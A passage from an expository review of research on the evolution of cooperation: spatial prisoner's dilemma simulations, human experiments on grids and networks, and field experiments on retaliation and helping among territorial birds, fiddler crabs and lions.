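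The earlier example, in which exploiting a cooperator pays T = 1.65 and mutual cooperation pays 1, shows how this can happen. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors along a straight edge switches to cooperation. If only one of them switches, the defectors on either side of it have four cooperating neighbours instead of three and earn 6.6, while the best-scoring cooperator next to them earns 6. They therefore keep defecting, and the new cooperator soon switches back. Defectors can still advance at corners. Huberman and Glance's players also played against themselves, which changes the numbers but not the argument.

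When players updated one at a time but reacted to outdated scores, more of them cooperated in the long run, and longer delays produced more cooperators.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Grilo and Correia, 2007) describes the exchange. Huberman and Glance had tried only one set of payoffs. The reply varied the payoffs, the timing and how strictly players copied the best neighbour, and cooperators survived under many of these conditions, including when players updated one at a time. But it presented the results as pictures of the grid, so readers could not tell how much the timing changed the level of cooperation.

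Grilo and Correia measured how cooperation changed with the share of players updating at once, on an 80 by 80 grid where each player had a fixed chance of updating at each step. When players nearly always copied their best neighbour, cooperation tended to fall as fewer of them updated at once. When they copied less strictly, it tended to rise. Comparing only the extremes could be misleading. In one case with T = 1.35, the share of cooperators differed by only 2 percentage points between all players updating at each step and a tenth of them updating, but by 23 points between all and half of them updating.

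### Copying a random neighbour, with mistakes

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, changed both the timing and the choice of role model. In their simulations, a random player compares itself with one random neighbour and adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / [1 + e<sup>−(difference in payoff)/K</sup>],

where K measures how often players make mistakes. With K = 0.5, a player copies a neighbour who earns 1 more in 88 percent of cases, and one who earns 1 less in 12 percent.

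With four neighbours and self-play, cooperators disappeared when T was above 1.85 at a noise level of K = 0.1, and above 1.66 at K = 0.5. With eight neighbours, they disappeared somewhere below 1.4 at every noise level Szabó and Tőke tried. If players always copy the best neighbour, cooperators in the same game can expand along straight edges up to T = 2. Choosing a neighbour at random removes this advantage, because a cooperator on the edge may compare itself with a defector instead of the high-earning cooperators behind it.

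Noise also helped cooperators when the temptation was small. On Nowak and May's grid, isolated defectors can survive indefinitely in fixed places, but with noise, small groups of them move around, merge when they collide, and sometimes vanish. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, this process eliminated defection when T was below 1.27.

### Which results survive a change of rule

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, compared copying rules. They simulated 10,000 players on grids with four, six or eight neighbours, on random networks with the same numbers of neighbours, and in a well-mixed population. Players always scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They varied the other two payoffs in small steps, which gave 1,681 games, and ran each game 100 times.

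In the prisoner's dilemma, a grid clearly increased cooperation only if players always copied their best neighbour. The effect practically disappeared if players compared themselves with a random neighbour, or chose among their neighbours with probabilities proportional to payoff. The timing of updates rarely mattered. The main exception was when players copied their best neighbour in a limited range of games, including the one Huberman and Glance had used.

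Hauert concluded from an earlier comparison that spatial structure often helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and that the copying rule makes little difference. Roca and colleagues object that he stopped his simulations after 48 steps, although populations of the size he used need well over a thousand steps to settle.

Roca and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the b/c > k rule. With eight neighbours, that rule requires b/c above 8, so the payoff from exploiting a cooperator must be less than 8/7 times the payoff from mutual cooperation. In their games it could be up to twice as large. The rule therefore covers only a small part of the prisoner's dilemmas they studied, and they also found that a grid had less effect under weak selection.

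Spatial structure helped cooperation much more reliably in the stag hunt, a game in which a player does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the only strategies are TFT and ALLD and w is above c/b. The benefit of a grid should therefore depend less on the copying rule for TFT players than for cooperators without memory. The rule still matters somewhat, since Ohtsuki and Nowak found that a network with birth-death updating makes established TFT easier to invade.

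A grid helps cooperation in the stag hunt because cooperators need to exceed the invasion barrier only in their own neighbourhood. In one of Roca and colleagues' examples, the barrier was 65 percent and half the players cooperated at the start, so cooperation would die out in a well-mixed population. On a grid with eight neighbours, some areas had more cooperators by chance, and these clusters grew until everyone cooperated, even though players compared themselves with random neighbours.

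The clusters grew easily because many of a player's neighbours on this grid are also neighbours of each other. A player who copies a cooperator is therefore usually next to several of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, and so does well too. On the grid with four neighbours, none of a player's neighbours are next to each other, and the results were much like those on a random network.

### Students on a small grid

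Because the copying rule matters so much for one-round cooperation, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues' *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) is useful for showing which rule people use. The experiment involved 400 biology students at three German universities, divided into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a virtual four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined. In each of 25 rounds, students chose one move to play against all four neighbours, then saw each neighbour's move and earnings. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten a computer moved everyone to a new random position every round.

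Cooperation started at 70.0 percent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 percent with changing ones. It then declined in both treatments, and the difference between them was never statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At first, 62 percent of choices were consistent with copying the best-scoring neighbour. The share of choices that copying could not explain shrank by about 4 percent per round. Students often switched moves even when all four neighbours had made the same move as them, leaving nobody different to copy. In this situation, cooperators switched 28 percent of the time and defectors 25 percent. Students were most likely to cooperate when all their neighbours had just cooperated, but even then they did so less than half the time.

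Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline with simulated players who sometimes chose at random and otherwise copied their best neighbour. The chance of a random choice was 76 percent in the first round and, by their formula, 30 percent in the last. With so much randomness, clusters break up before they grow, and the result is almost the same whether neighbours stay fixed or change.

Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, argued that 25 rounds may have been too few. When they continued the simulation with this declining randomness, payoffs and cooperation recovered after about 40 rounds, so they recommended experiments of at least 60. However, players in that version of the simulation also played against themselves, which favours cooperators and was not part of the experiment. Helbing and Yu also pointed out that the randomness led to higher average payoffs over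 the 25 rounds than strict copying would have, so the students may have had a reason to keep experimenting.

### A larger grid and a longer game

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, ran a longer experiment on a larger grid. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 grid with opposite edges joined, where each student had eight neighbours and again chose one move for all of them. The two experiments compare as follows, with payoffs in euro cents per neighbour:

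| | German students | Madrid students |
|---|---|---|
| Players on each grid | 16 | 169 |
| Neighbours | 4 | 8 |
| Rounds in each part | 25 | 47 to 60 |
| Mutual cooperation | 30 | 7 |
| Exploiting a cooperator | 40 | 10 |
| Mutual defection | 10 | 0 |
| Being exploited | 0 | 0 |

The Madrid payoffs correspond to T = 1.43 on Nowak and May's grid. At this value, cooperators usually occupy most of the grid if players copy their best neighbour, but die out in Szabó and Tőke's noisy version with eight neighbours. When Grujić and colleagues simulated copying the best neighbour on a grid as small as the one in their experiment, either nobody or almost everybody ended up cooperating, depending on the starting position.

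The students first played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the computer reshuffled everyone each round, and then 58 rounds with new fixed neighbours. In the first part, cooperation began above 50 percent, fell, and levelled off after about 25 rounds. With reshuffling, it stayed around 20 percent. When neighbours became fixed again, it rose to 32 percent and then fell back. In the later rounds of each part, cooperation was about the same. A fixed grid thus encouraged people to try cooperating, but they did not keep it up, and cooperation had not recovered after 40 rounds.

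A single population played all three parts in the same order, so some of the differences between the parts come from experience. For example, cooperation was low at the start of the reshuffled part, compared with 70 percent among German students who had not played before.

More than 70 percent of the Madrid students' choices could have been copies of the best-scoring neighbour's move, but with only two possible moves, many choices will match by chance. Grujić and colleagues found a similar share of matches when they assigned the recorded sequences of moves to random places on the grid. In the questionnaire afterwards, no student reported copying their most successful neighbour. A decade later, in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) still described the evidence for such copying in network experiments as little to none.

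### Responding to what neighbours did

Most of the Madrid students responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, and the response depended on their own last move. In the final part, students who had just cooperated were more than 50 percent likely to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and the likelihood rose with every further cooperator. Students who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call such people "moody conditional cooperators". The rest mostly ignored their neighbours:

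| Number of students | First fixed grid | Reshuffled | Second fixed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Responded to their neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

When the computer reshuffled the students, those who had just cooperated no longer became more cooperative as more of their neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues therefore interpret the behaviour on the fixed grids as reciprocity, which makes little sense if the people who helped you are no longer your neighbours. But when Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the choices of the 400 students in the German experiment, in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, they found that students changed their moves in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. The groups there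 were so small that a student with changing neighbours still had a 4 in 15 chance of meeting any particular player again in the next round, compared with 8 in 168 in Madrid.

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2012 to test whether cooperation increases when some people have many more neighbours than others. The players were 1,229 final-year students from 42 secondary schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, as *Gender Differences in Cooperation* describes. Some played on a square grid and others on a network where the number of neighbours varied. Many cooperated at first, but cooperation declined on both, and the varied network gave no advantage. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* (2018) argues that a single game of fewer than 71 rounds may give a misleading picture of the long-run outcome. In its model, varied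 networks favour cooperation only when they also have fewer connections.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, then modelled a population of such people, made up of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. They found the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population as on very different networks.

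In the models, clusters of cooperators grow because they earn more and their neighbours copy them. Moody conditional cooperators respond to what their neighbours did, not to what they earned, so a cluster's success gives it no extra influence over them. Clustering alone also makes little difference if their chance of cooperating changes roughly in a straight line with the number of neighbours who cooperated, as Grujić and colleagues assumed when they fitted it. For example, two people who have just cooperated, one with two cooperating neighbours and one with six, will then cooperate about as often on average as two who have four each.

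### What could explain the different result of Rand and colleagues

David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues got a different result in 2014, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. Cooperation stayed high on fixed networks when b/c was larger than the number of neighbours. It declined when b/c was lower, or when players' positions changed every round.

The payoffs explain part of the difference. The German students' game was a donation game with b = 30 and c = 10, plus 10 cents that everyone received regardless. So b/c was 3, as in the running example, but each student had four neighbours, so the b/c > k rule requires a ratio above 4. For a population of only 16, the exact condition for death-birth updating is stricter and requires a ratio above 7. The theory therefore did not predict more cooperation with fixed neighbours in this experiment, and the lack of an effect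 is not evidence against the rule.

The Madrid game is harder to compare, because a cooperator there lost nothing by meeting a defector. In a donation game where a player earns 10/7 as much from exploiting a cooperator as from mutual cooperation, b/c is 3.3, and each student had eight neighbours. This comparison understates how favourable the Madrid game was to cooperation, but the gap between 3.3 and 8 is large.

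Rand and colleagues' result agrees with the rule, but this could happen even if people do not spread strategies as the theory assumes. The rule comes from a model in which neighbours compete to fill empty places, whereas people in the other experiments responded to their neighbours' behaviour. Reciprocity can lead to the same threshold. A player who must treat all k neighbours alike gives up kc to cooperate. If this persuades one neighbour who would otherwise have defected to cooperate in the next round, the player gains b. The player then comes out ahead if b is larger than kc, or b/c is above k, even if nobody copies anybody. If it persuades two such neighbours, b/c only has to exceed k/2.

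The effects of repetition and clustering are also hard to separate in these experiments. People with fixed neighbours can form clusters, but they also meet the same partners again. Reshuffling removes both, so either could explain a difference between the treatments.

The result also depends on whether people choose one move for everyone or a separate move for each neighbour. Suppose that three of a player's four neighbours cooperate and the fourth defects. With one move for everyone, the player can punish the defector only by also defecting against the three cooperators, who may respond by defecting against their own neighbours. One defector can set off a decline in cooperation among people who would all prefer to reciprocate. With separate moves, the player can stop helping the defector and keep cooperating with the other three. Each partnership is then a separate repeated game, in which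 cooperating with a TFT partner gives a higher payoff than defecting if w is above c/b, however many neighbours the player has.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's TFT players choose a separate move for each neighbour, so experiments that require one move for all neighbours do not test their prediction that networks help TFT. These experiments are closer to Nowak and May's model, but with players who remember the last round. In *Incipient Cognition Solves the Spatial Reciprocity Conundrum of Cooperation*, Vukov, Santos and Pacheco (2011) gave simulated players on a grid the ability to tell their partners apart and treat them differently. They conclude that this ability overcomes a limitation of spatial structure, which on its own supports cooperation only under a narrow range of conditions.

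### Learning within a lifetime

These experiments show how people change their behaviour over an hour or two. In genetic evolution, by contrast, a strategy can spread without any neighbour noticing its success. The finding that people do not copy their best neighbour is therefore a serious problem for Nowak and May's model as a description of human learning, but not as a description of microbes or of animals with inherited strategies. Grujić and colleagues themselves suggest that the model may apply to bacteria.

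The experiments also don't show how conditional cooperation evolved, and neither does the experiment in Papua New Guinea. In Madrid, cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators earned similar amounts on average, especially on the second fixed grid, so none of them had much to gain by changing to another type. This is weak evidence that conditional cooperation could persist, because the payoffs were small sums of money over about 50 rounds, and their effect on reproduction is unknown.

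Researchers can use learning programs to search for strategies that neither theorists nor experimental subjects have thought of. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained programs by trial and error to play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against well-known strategies and each other. The best strategy they found mostly copies the partner's last move, like TFT. However, it still cooperates in the second round if it cooperated in the first and its partner defected, and it cooperates again after two rounds of mutual defection.

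Su and colleagues then let simulated players copy this strategy and its competitors according to payoff. It became dominant in a well-mixed population, on a grid, and on a network where a few players have very many neighbours, but it took much longer to spread on the grid and the network. The programs had learned the strategy before these simulations, so the results do not show what programs would learn from their neighbours. The results agree with Ohtsuki and Nowak's finding that the number of neighbours makes little difference to reciprocators when games are long.

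## Do territorial neighbours cooperate by reciprocity?

A bird that holds a territory deals with the same few neighbours for weeks or months, much like a player on a grid. According to Broom and Rychtář, network models suit such animals if their territories do not overlap. But a territory owner can treat each neighbour separately, which the students in the grid experiments could not do.

If neighbours play something like TFT, they should show restraint towards each other, or help each other, for as long as the relationship lasts. An owner should retaliate against a neighbour who intrudes or refuses to help, but not against the others. Owners should also cooperate less where their neighbours change often, because the continuation probability w is lower.

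Restraint between neighbours is weak evidence of reciprocity, because unconditional cooperators also show restraint. In simulations in *The Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Populations* (Olendorf, 2001), strategies that cooperated almost unconditionally evolved when populations were divided into very small subpopulations. Strategies resembling tit-for-tat (TFT) were most common when the subpopulations were slightly larger. Field researchers have therefore concentrated on whether neighbours retaliate.

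### Dear enemies

Many territorial animals respond less aggressively to neighbours than to strangers. Biologists call this the dear enemy effect, after a phrase that James Fisher used in 1954. They usually test it in songbirds by playing recorded songs. When the recording is played from the boundary with a neighbour, the territory owner reacts weakly to that neighbour's song but strongly to a stranger's. Owners also react strongly if the neighbour's song comes from the wrong side of the territory, so they recognise both the singer and where he belongs.

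Restraint saves both neighbours time, energy and the risk of injury. Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, sets out how it could nevertheless be a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Neighbour respects the boundary | Neighbour intrudes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner respects the boundary | Second best: little need for defence | Worst: may lose space or a mate |
| Owner intrudes | Best: gains space without a fight | Third best: constant fighting and guarding |

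The entry marked "best" is doubtful, because the boundary may already lie where additional space would take more effort to defend than it is worth. The game would then be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The ecologist Thomas Getty asked in 1987 why territorial neighbours should form defensive coalitions, and analysed their relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who helps a neighbour against an intruder takes a risk for someone else's territory. But the owner may benefit directly, because if the intruder replaced the neighbour, the owner would probably have to fight over the boundary again.

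Whether helping is a dilemma depends on the size of this direct benefit. Suppose that helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the neighbour, and that a new neighbour would cost the helper 4 in additional fights. If help raises the neighbour's chance of keeping the territory by 30 percentage points, the helper saves 1.2 on average, which exceeds the cost of helping even if the neighbour never returns the favour. If help raises the chance by only 20 points, the helper saves 0.8 and has a net cost of 0.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but TFT players can solve it easily because w has to exceed only 0.2/3, or about 0.07. Without the direct benefit, w would have to exceed one-third.

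By-product mutualism is ordinary selfish behaviour that happens to benefit others. In pseudo-reciprocity, a related idea that *Game theory in biology* credits to Richard Connor, an animal invests in another because it benefits from what the other does anyway out of self-interest. A territory owner that helps a peaceful neighbour to stay next door could be an example. The animal doesn't need to guard against cheating in either case, so retaliation is the natural thing to look for when testing for reciprocity.

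### Retaliation after an intrusion

Godard tested for retaliation among hooded warblers, small migratory songbirds, in a forest in North Carolina. She first played a neighbour's song from just inside the boundary he shared with the territory's owner. She then simulated two intrusions by playing songs from at least 50 metres inside the territory. The songs were the same neighbour's in one treatment and a stranger's in the other. At least 45 minutes later, she repeated the first playback at the boundary. Twelve males took part in both treatments, eight to ten days apart and with a different neighbour each time. Godard analysed the results for ten of them.

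After an apparent intrusion by the neighbour, the owners responded more strongly to him at the boundary on all seven measures, including how fast and how closely they approached the speaker. After an apparent intrusion by a stranger, their response increased on only three measures, and the changes were much smaller. Once owners approached the intruder, they had reacted about equally to neighbours and strangers, so general excitement does not explain the difference. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* (2009) also reports retaliation in song sparrows. Owners became more aggressive towards a neighbour who had intruded than towards one who had not.

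These results show that owners respond to what a particular neighbour has done, but not that the neighbours are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, too, an owner does better to fight an intruding neighbour than to give way. Godard argues that neighbours would have no reason to challenge each other if they could gain nothing by expanding, and she observed that the few males with two mates typically had very large territories. But she did not measure the gains and losses, and she acknowledges that intruding on a peaceful neighbour may leave an owner no better off.

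A simpler explanation is that an intrusion makes the neighbour look more dangerous. Ron Ydenberg and colleagues proposed in 1988 that neighbours are in a war of attrition, a contest in which each side decides how much time and energy to spend before giving up. Familiar neighbours rarely fight because they already know roughly who would win. If one of them intrudes, the owner concludes that the intruder has more to gain than before and puts more effort into defence. Godard thinks this fits her results, but doubts that the model suits repeated contests between the same two birds. She also thinks both explanations could be true, because a bird could carry out a TFT-like strategy by reassessing its neighbour.

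Olendorf found evidence of such assessment in red-winged blackbirds, whose males often have several females on their territory. As in the warblers, a simulated intrusion by a neighbour made males more aggressive towards both the speaker and the real neighbour. Males were also more aggressive towards neighbours who had fathered young on their territory. This may not have been retaliation, because females often mate with other males away from the territory, where the owner cannot see them. Males were also more aggressive towards neighbours who had fathered many young with other males' mates anywhere in the population. They may therefore have been reacting to how attractive a neighbour was to females, without knowing whether he had mated with their own.

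### Blackbirds that stop helping

Intrusion experiments cannot easily separate retaliation from self-defence, because both make an owner more aggressive. Experiments on helping are more informative because retaliation in them means helping less.

Male red-winged blackbirds often join their neighbours in attacking a predator near a nest. *Cooperative nest defence in red-winged blackbirds* (Olendorf, Getty and Scribner, 2004) tested whether males stop helping a neighbour that has refused to help. Olendorf's thesis describes the method. He placed a stuffed crow on the boundary between two territories in Michigan, recorded how strongly both males defended against it, and then caught one of them. In six trials he kept this male in a covered cage and played its song from its territory, so that it seemed to be at home but unwilling to help. In six control trials he released the male before presenting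 the crow. The next day, he presented the crow again with both males free to respond.

Males whose neighbour had seemed to refuse defended less strongly, both then and the next day. Control males defended more strongly than they had at first, perhaps because they had learned they could attack the crow without being hurt.

A male might defend less because attacking a crow alone is dangerous. Olendorf points out that this explains the first decline but not the second, when the neighbour was back and defending as usual. He concludes that the males were retaliating. However, a male who had recently been left alone might have expected to be left alone again and approached the crow more cautiously. Each presentation lasted only three minutes, so he had little time to correct this expectation. Each treatment also had only six males, so the result needs support from other studies.

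Genetic tests provided evidence against two other explanations. Males were no more cooperative with closely related neighbours, so kinship does not seem to explain their help. Males that had sired young in a neighbour's nest also defended it no more strongly than randomly chosen neighbours at the same distance did. Nests with young from outside the pair attracted fewer helpers. But earlier studies elsewhere had found that males were more likely to defend nests in which they had young, and that such nests were more successful. Olendorf and colleagues suggest that what maintains cooperation may vary between populations of the same species.

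### Flycatchers that refuse to mob

Researchers have also studied mobbing, in which several birds harass a predator until it leaves, in a series of experiments on pied flycatchers in Latvia. These small migratory birds readily nest in boxes, so researchers can choose how far apart neighbours live.

In the first experiment in *Mobbing Behaviour in Birds* (Krama 2007), the boxes stood in pairs 34 to 47 metres apart. The researchers put a stuffed owl at one box while holding the neighbouring parents captive for 15 minutes and playing recordings of their alarm calls. An hour later, they moved the owl to the neighbours' box. Of the 17 pairs of neighbours that had failed to help, only four now received help. In a control group of another 17, where no birds had been held captive, all the neighbours helped each other.

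Krams, Krama and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental evidence of reciprocal altruism in the pied flycatcher*, then gave birds a choice between two neighbours. They used groups of three boxes about 50 metres apart. When the owl appeared at the first box, one neighbouring pair was free to help and always did, while the other was held captive and could not. An hour later, an owl appeared at each neighbour's box at the same time. The pair from the first box helped the neighbours who had helped them and ignored the others. According to Krama, this experiment involved 32 groups.

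This might be by-product mutualism. An owl 50 metres away could soon threaten a bird's own nest, so the bird benefits from driving it off. Mobbing is safer with company, and the neighbours who had helped before were more likely to help again. On this view, the birds chose the safer mob and were not punishing anyone.

A control experiment with 16 more groups makes this explanation less convincing. This time the only owl in the second trial was at the box of the pair that had been captive. The first pair still stayed away, although the released pair was mobbing the owl and a helper would not have been alone. The third pair almost always joined in. The released pair's behaviour therefore did not deter all its neighbours, and a neighbour's refusal depended on whether the released pair had previously failed to help it.

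The researchers did not test whether the neighbours were relatives or had young in each other's nests. But because they tossed a coin to decide which pair to capture, neither is likely to explain why birds consistently favoured the pair that had not been captured.

Distance changes how much a bird gains directly from mobbing. Krama, Vrublevska and colleagues (2012), in *You mob my owl, I'll mob yours*, found that pairs living 20 to 24 metres apart always helped, whatever their neighbours had done before. Pairs living 69 to 84 metres apart helped only those who had helped them. This fits the idea that a nearby owl is an immediate danger to the pair itself, while one further away mainly endangers the neighbours. Since birds in the first experiment already refused to help at 34 to 47 metres, self-interest alone seems to stop being enough to motivate helping at quite a short distance.

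A strict TFT player would also punish a neighbour who was unable to help, which could end cooperation permanently. In *The excuse principle can maintain cooperation through forgivable defection* (Krams, Kokko and colleagues, 2013), flycatchers forgave neighbours they apparently perceived as unable to join the mob. This makes their behaviour more robust than TFT, but requires them to distinguish neighbours who cannot help from those who will not.

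### When helping serves the helper

A later experiment on the same species, reported in *Extra-pair paternity explains cooperation in a bird species* (2022), found a selfish reason to help. Males with offspring in a neighbouring nest joined mobs more often than other males, came closer to the predator and attacked it more aggressively. Krams and his co-authors suggest that females may gain better protection for their nests by mating with neighbours.

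Lifjeld and Slagsvold (2022), in *Female extra-pair copulation for direct fitness benefits*, accept that males defend their own offspring in neighbouring nests but question how the offspring came to be there. Male flycatchers often try to hold a second nest site, and another male may take over both the site and the female there. The first male may then have fathered some of the eggs, even though the female never mated outside her current pair. Either way, the male who helps is protecting his own young. However, they also note that broods with more than one father are uncommon in this species. Shared paternity is therefore unlikely to explain why all 17 pairs of neighbours in the first control group helped each other.

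*Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods* models the same idea. In the model, males cooperate with their neighbours because they may have young in several nests. This could produce both restraint and joint defence without reciprocity.

Fiddler crabs are probably the clearest case of an owner protecting its own interests by helping a neighbour. Animals that share a territory, such as lions, often defend it together, but there are few known examples of owners leaving their own territory to defend another's. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review, lists the Australian fiddler crab *Uca mjoebergi* as one. Patricia Backwell and Michael Jennions observed that some owners help particular neighbours fight off intruders. Their explanation was that if the neighbour lost, the owner would have to settle a new boundary with a stranger, who might be stronger than the current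 neighbour.

Intruders' choice of opponents supports this explanation. *Territorial battles between fiddler crab species* reports that fiddler crabs usually choose to fight smaller owners, whom they are more likely to defeat. A successful intruder will therefore often be larger than the crab it replaces. A helper can benefit from keeping its smaller neighbour even if that neighbour never helps in return, as in the earlier calculation, where helping lost the helper 1 but saved it 1.2. To demonstrate reciprocity, a study would have to show that crabs stop helping neighbours who have refused to help them.

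The same review mentions that neighbouring rock pipits stop fighting each other when an intruder arrives and drive it away together. Neighbouring chipping sparrows sometimes respond jointly to a simulated intruder. Each owner benefits directly from driving away a bird that may try to take its territory, so joint action against an intruder is weaker evidence of reciprocity than the flycatchers' refusals.

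### Do stable neighbours cooperate more?

The prediction about turnover has been tested less than the one about retaliation. Krama describes an experiment in 24 areas, each with one pair of chaffinches living among year-round residents of other species and another pair living among newly arrived migrants. Early in the season, chaffinches with permanent neighbours actively mobbed a stuffed owl near their nest, while those among migrants responded weakly or not at all. A week later, once the migrants had settled, both groups mobbed equally.

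This fits the idea that birds cooperate when they expect to meet again. But whenever the chaffinches mobbed, more than half of their neighbours joined in, even early in the season. The change was in their willingness to start mobbing. The researchers also compared existing neighbourhoods without changing how often neighbours were replaced, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Results from red-winged blackbirds are contradictory. In Washington State, Les Beletsky and Gordon Orians found that males with familiar neighbours had more successful nests, and that females preferred to nest with such males. But in Ontario, Olendorf reports that males with at least one unfamiliar neighbour did better. In great tits, females had the greatest reproductive success when they knew many of the neighbouring males from an earlier season. This may reflect cooperation in defence. It may also reflect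 the model's alternative explanation, that familiar males have young in each other's nests.

In Ontario, Weatherhead found in *Effects of female reproductive success of familiarity and experience* that 55 percent of territorial males returned the following year, and 81 percent of these took up the same territory. If males return independently of each other, two neighbours have about a 20 percent chance of both being back in place. But a male who returns to his territory has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of four former neighbours there.

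With b = 3 and c = 1, a 20 percent chance of meeting again is too low for TFT, so cooperation based on one exchange of help per year would fail. Neighbours may meet many times within a breeding season, so w from one encounter to the next can be much higher. Most of the reward for cooperating would therefore have to come in the same season.

### Has anyone measured the payoffs?

These field experiments, especially the flycatcher experiments with three boxes, are good evidence that some birds base their behaviour on what a neighbour has done. But none of them showed that the neighbours are in a prisoner's dilemma. That would require comparing the reproductive success of animals that cooperate with that of animals that defect, both when the neighbour cooperates and when it defects. Without that comparison, it is still an assumption that a bird would do better in the short term by refusing to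 help.

The blackbird site was particularly unsuitable for measuring the benefit of help. A fence kept out most predators and nearly all nests succeeded, so extra defence could achieve little. Weatherhead, in *Nest defence as shareable paternal care in red-winged blackbirds*, found that males had defended successful nests more aggressively than those that failed. This suggests that defence is valuable, but it does not show how much a neighbour's help adds.

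Neighbours can also be useful without intending to help. *Red-winged blackbirds nesting nearer to yellow warbler and conspecific nests* reports that blackbirds with close neighbours suffered less from other birds laying eggs in their nests. Joint mobbing may explain this, but so may the warblers' alarm calls or the larger number of nests for the intruder to choose from.

Krama and her colleagues come closest to measuring what birds lose by mobbing predators. They placed nest boxes in pairs at 56 sites, each box containing a quail egg, and played recorded mobbing calls from one box of each pair. Predators robbed 13 of the boxes with calls and only one of the silent boxes. In a second experiment at 78 sites, predators robbed 22 of the boxes where calls played for 15 minutes and only one where they played for two minutes. Pine martens, which eat eggs and nestlings, apparently use the calls to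 find nests.

Mobbing can thus endanger a brood, but mainly the one near the calling birds, and a helper calls at its neighbour's nest. In the second experiment, predators almost never robbed the boxes with short calls, although these were only 70 to 85 metres from the boxes with long calls. The helper's own young may therefore face little additional risk from martens. The helper still risks injury from the owl and loses time for feeding its brood, but the experiments measured neither.

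## Why do animals that live in groups help each other?

A flycatcher can help only the few pairs that nest nearby. An animal that lives in a group usually has more partners to choose from, and it may share food with them, groom them, feed their young or fight beside them. Some groups are much more stable than others. Lionesses belong to prides that hold the same territory for generations, while guppies, which are small freshwater fish, often move between shoals.

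The main explanations for cooperation predict different patterns of help in such groups:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Animals help those who have helped them, and give less to those who stop |
| Kinship | Animals help close relatives most |
| Competition between groups | Animals do more for their own group when rivals threaten it |
| Sorting by movement | Helpful animals end up in the same groups as each other |

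Help between relatives can be hard to tell apart from reciprocity. In a stable family group, an animal's relatives are also the ones it meets most often and the ones that help it most. Their help will then look reciprocal even if none of them keeps track of favours.

### Lionesses that hang back

When lionesses hear strange females roaring in their territory, they approach the intruders together and risk injury or death. A lioness who hangs back avoids much of the risk but still benefits from the territory. In a 1995 study, Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer tested how her companions respond. Over two years, they played recordings of unfamiliar females to eight prides, 6 to 15 times each, from a loudspeaker 200 metres away.

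Some lionesses consistently led the approach and others consistently lagged behind, according to Grinnell (2002), in *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions*. Six leaders heard a single intruder once in the company of another leader and once with a laggard. Their average responses were:

| Companion | Leader's time to cover 100 metres | Companion's delay | Leader's glances back |
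|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader | 110 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.0 |
| A laggard | 192 seconds | 72 seconds | 4.3 |

The leaders evidently knew which companions were unreliable, but they still approached with a laggard. TFT players would have refused after her last failure to help. The leaders reached the loudspeaker well before the laggard, and a real intruder could have attacked them before she arrived. They did approach more slowly, but this may have been caution rather than punishment, since a leader with an unreliable companion is in more danger.

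Of the twelve laggards that Heinsohn and Packer studied, three lagged least when the pride most needed them, three lagged most at such times, and six behaved the same whatever the odds. Researchers have found little evidence that laggards repay leaders in other ways. Laggards do not seem to take the lead in hunting, and leaders get no additional food or mates. Leaders are also no larger than laggards, and lionesses seem to become one or the other by the age of eight months, long before they are fully grown.

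Grinnell concludes that leading lionesses tolerate laggards because losing the territory would be worse. If too few lionesses lead, the whole pride loses its territory, so a lioness benefits from lagging only while laggards are uncommon. This resembles the snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors can coexist without reciprocity.

Kinship may also make leaders more tolerant. DNA tests in *A Molecular Genetic Analysis of Kinship and Cooperation in African Lions* (1991) showed that the females in a pride are always closely related, so lionesses are poor subjects for testing how much kinship matters. Males are better subjects because they form coalitions to take over prides, and these can include relatives or strangers. In *Cooperation in male lions*, Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995) found that males defended their pride regardless of how closely related their companions were or how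 those companions behaved.

A male lion has a strong selfish reason to keep his companions alive. In the long-term records, only one of 29 lone males took over a pride, compared with 13 of 26 pairs. A male who lets his only companion die could therefore lose most of his chance of fathering cubs, so he can benefit from protecting his companion even if the favour is never returned. This is a by-product benefit, like the one a fiddler crab gets from keeping a weak neighbour.

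### Do rival groups make animals more helpful?

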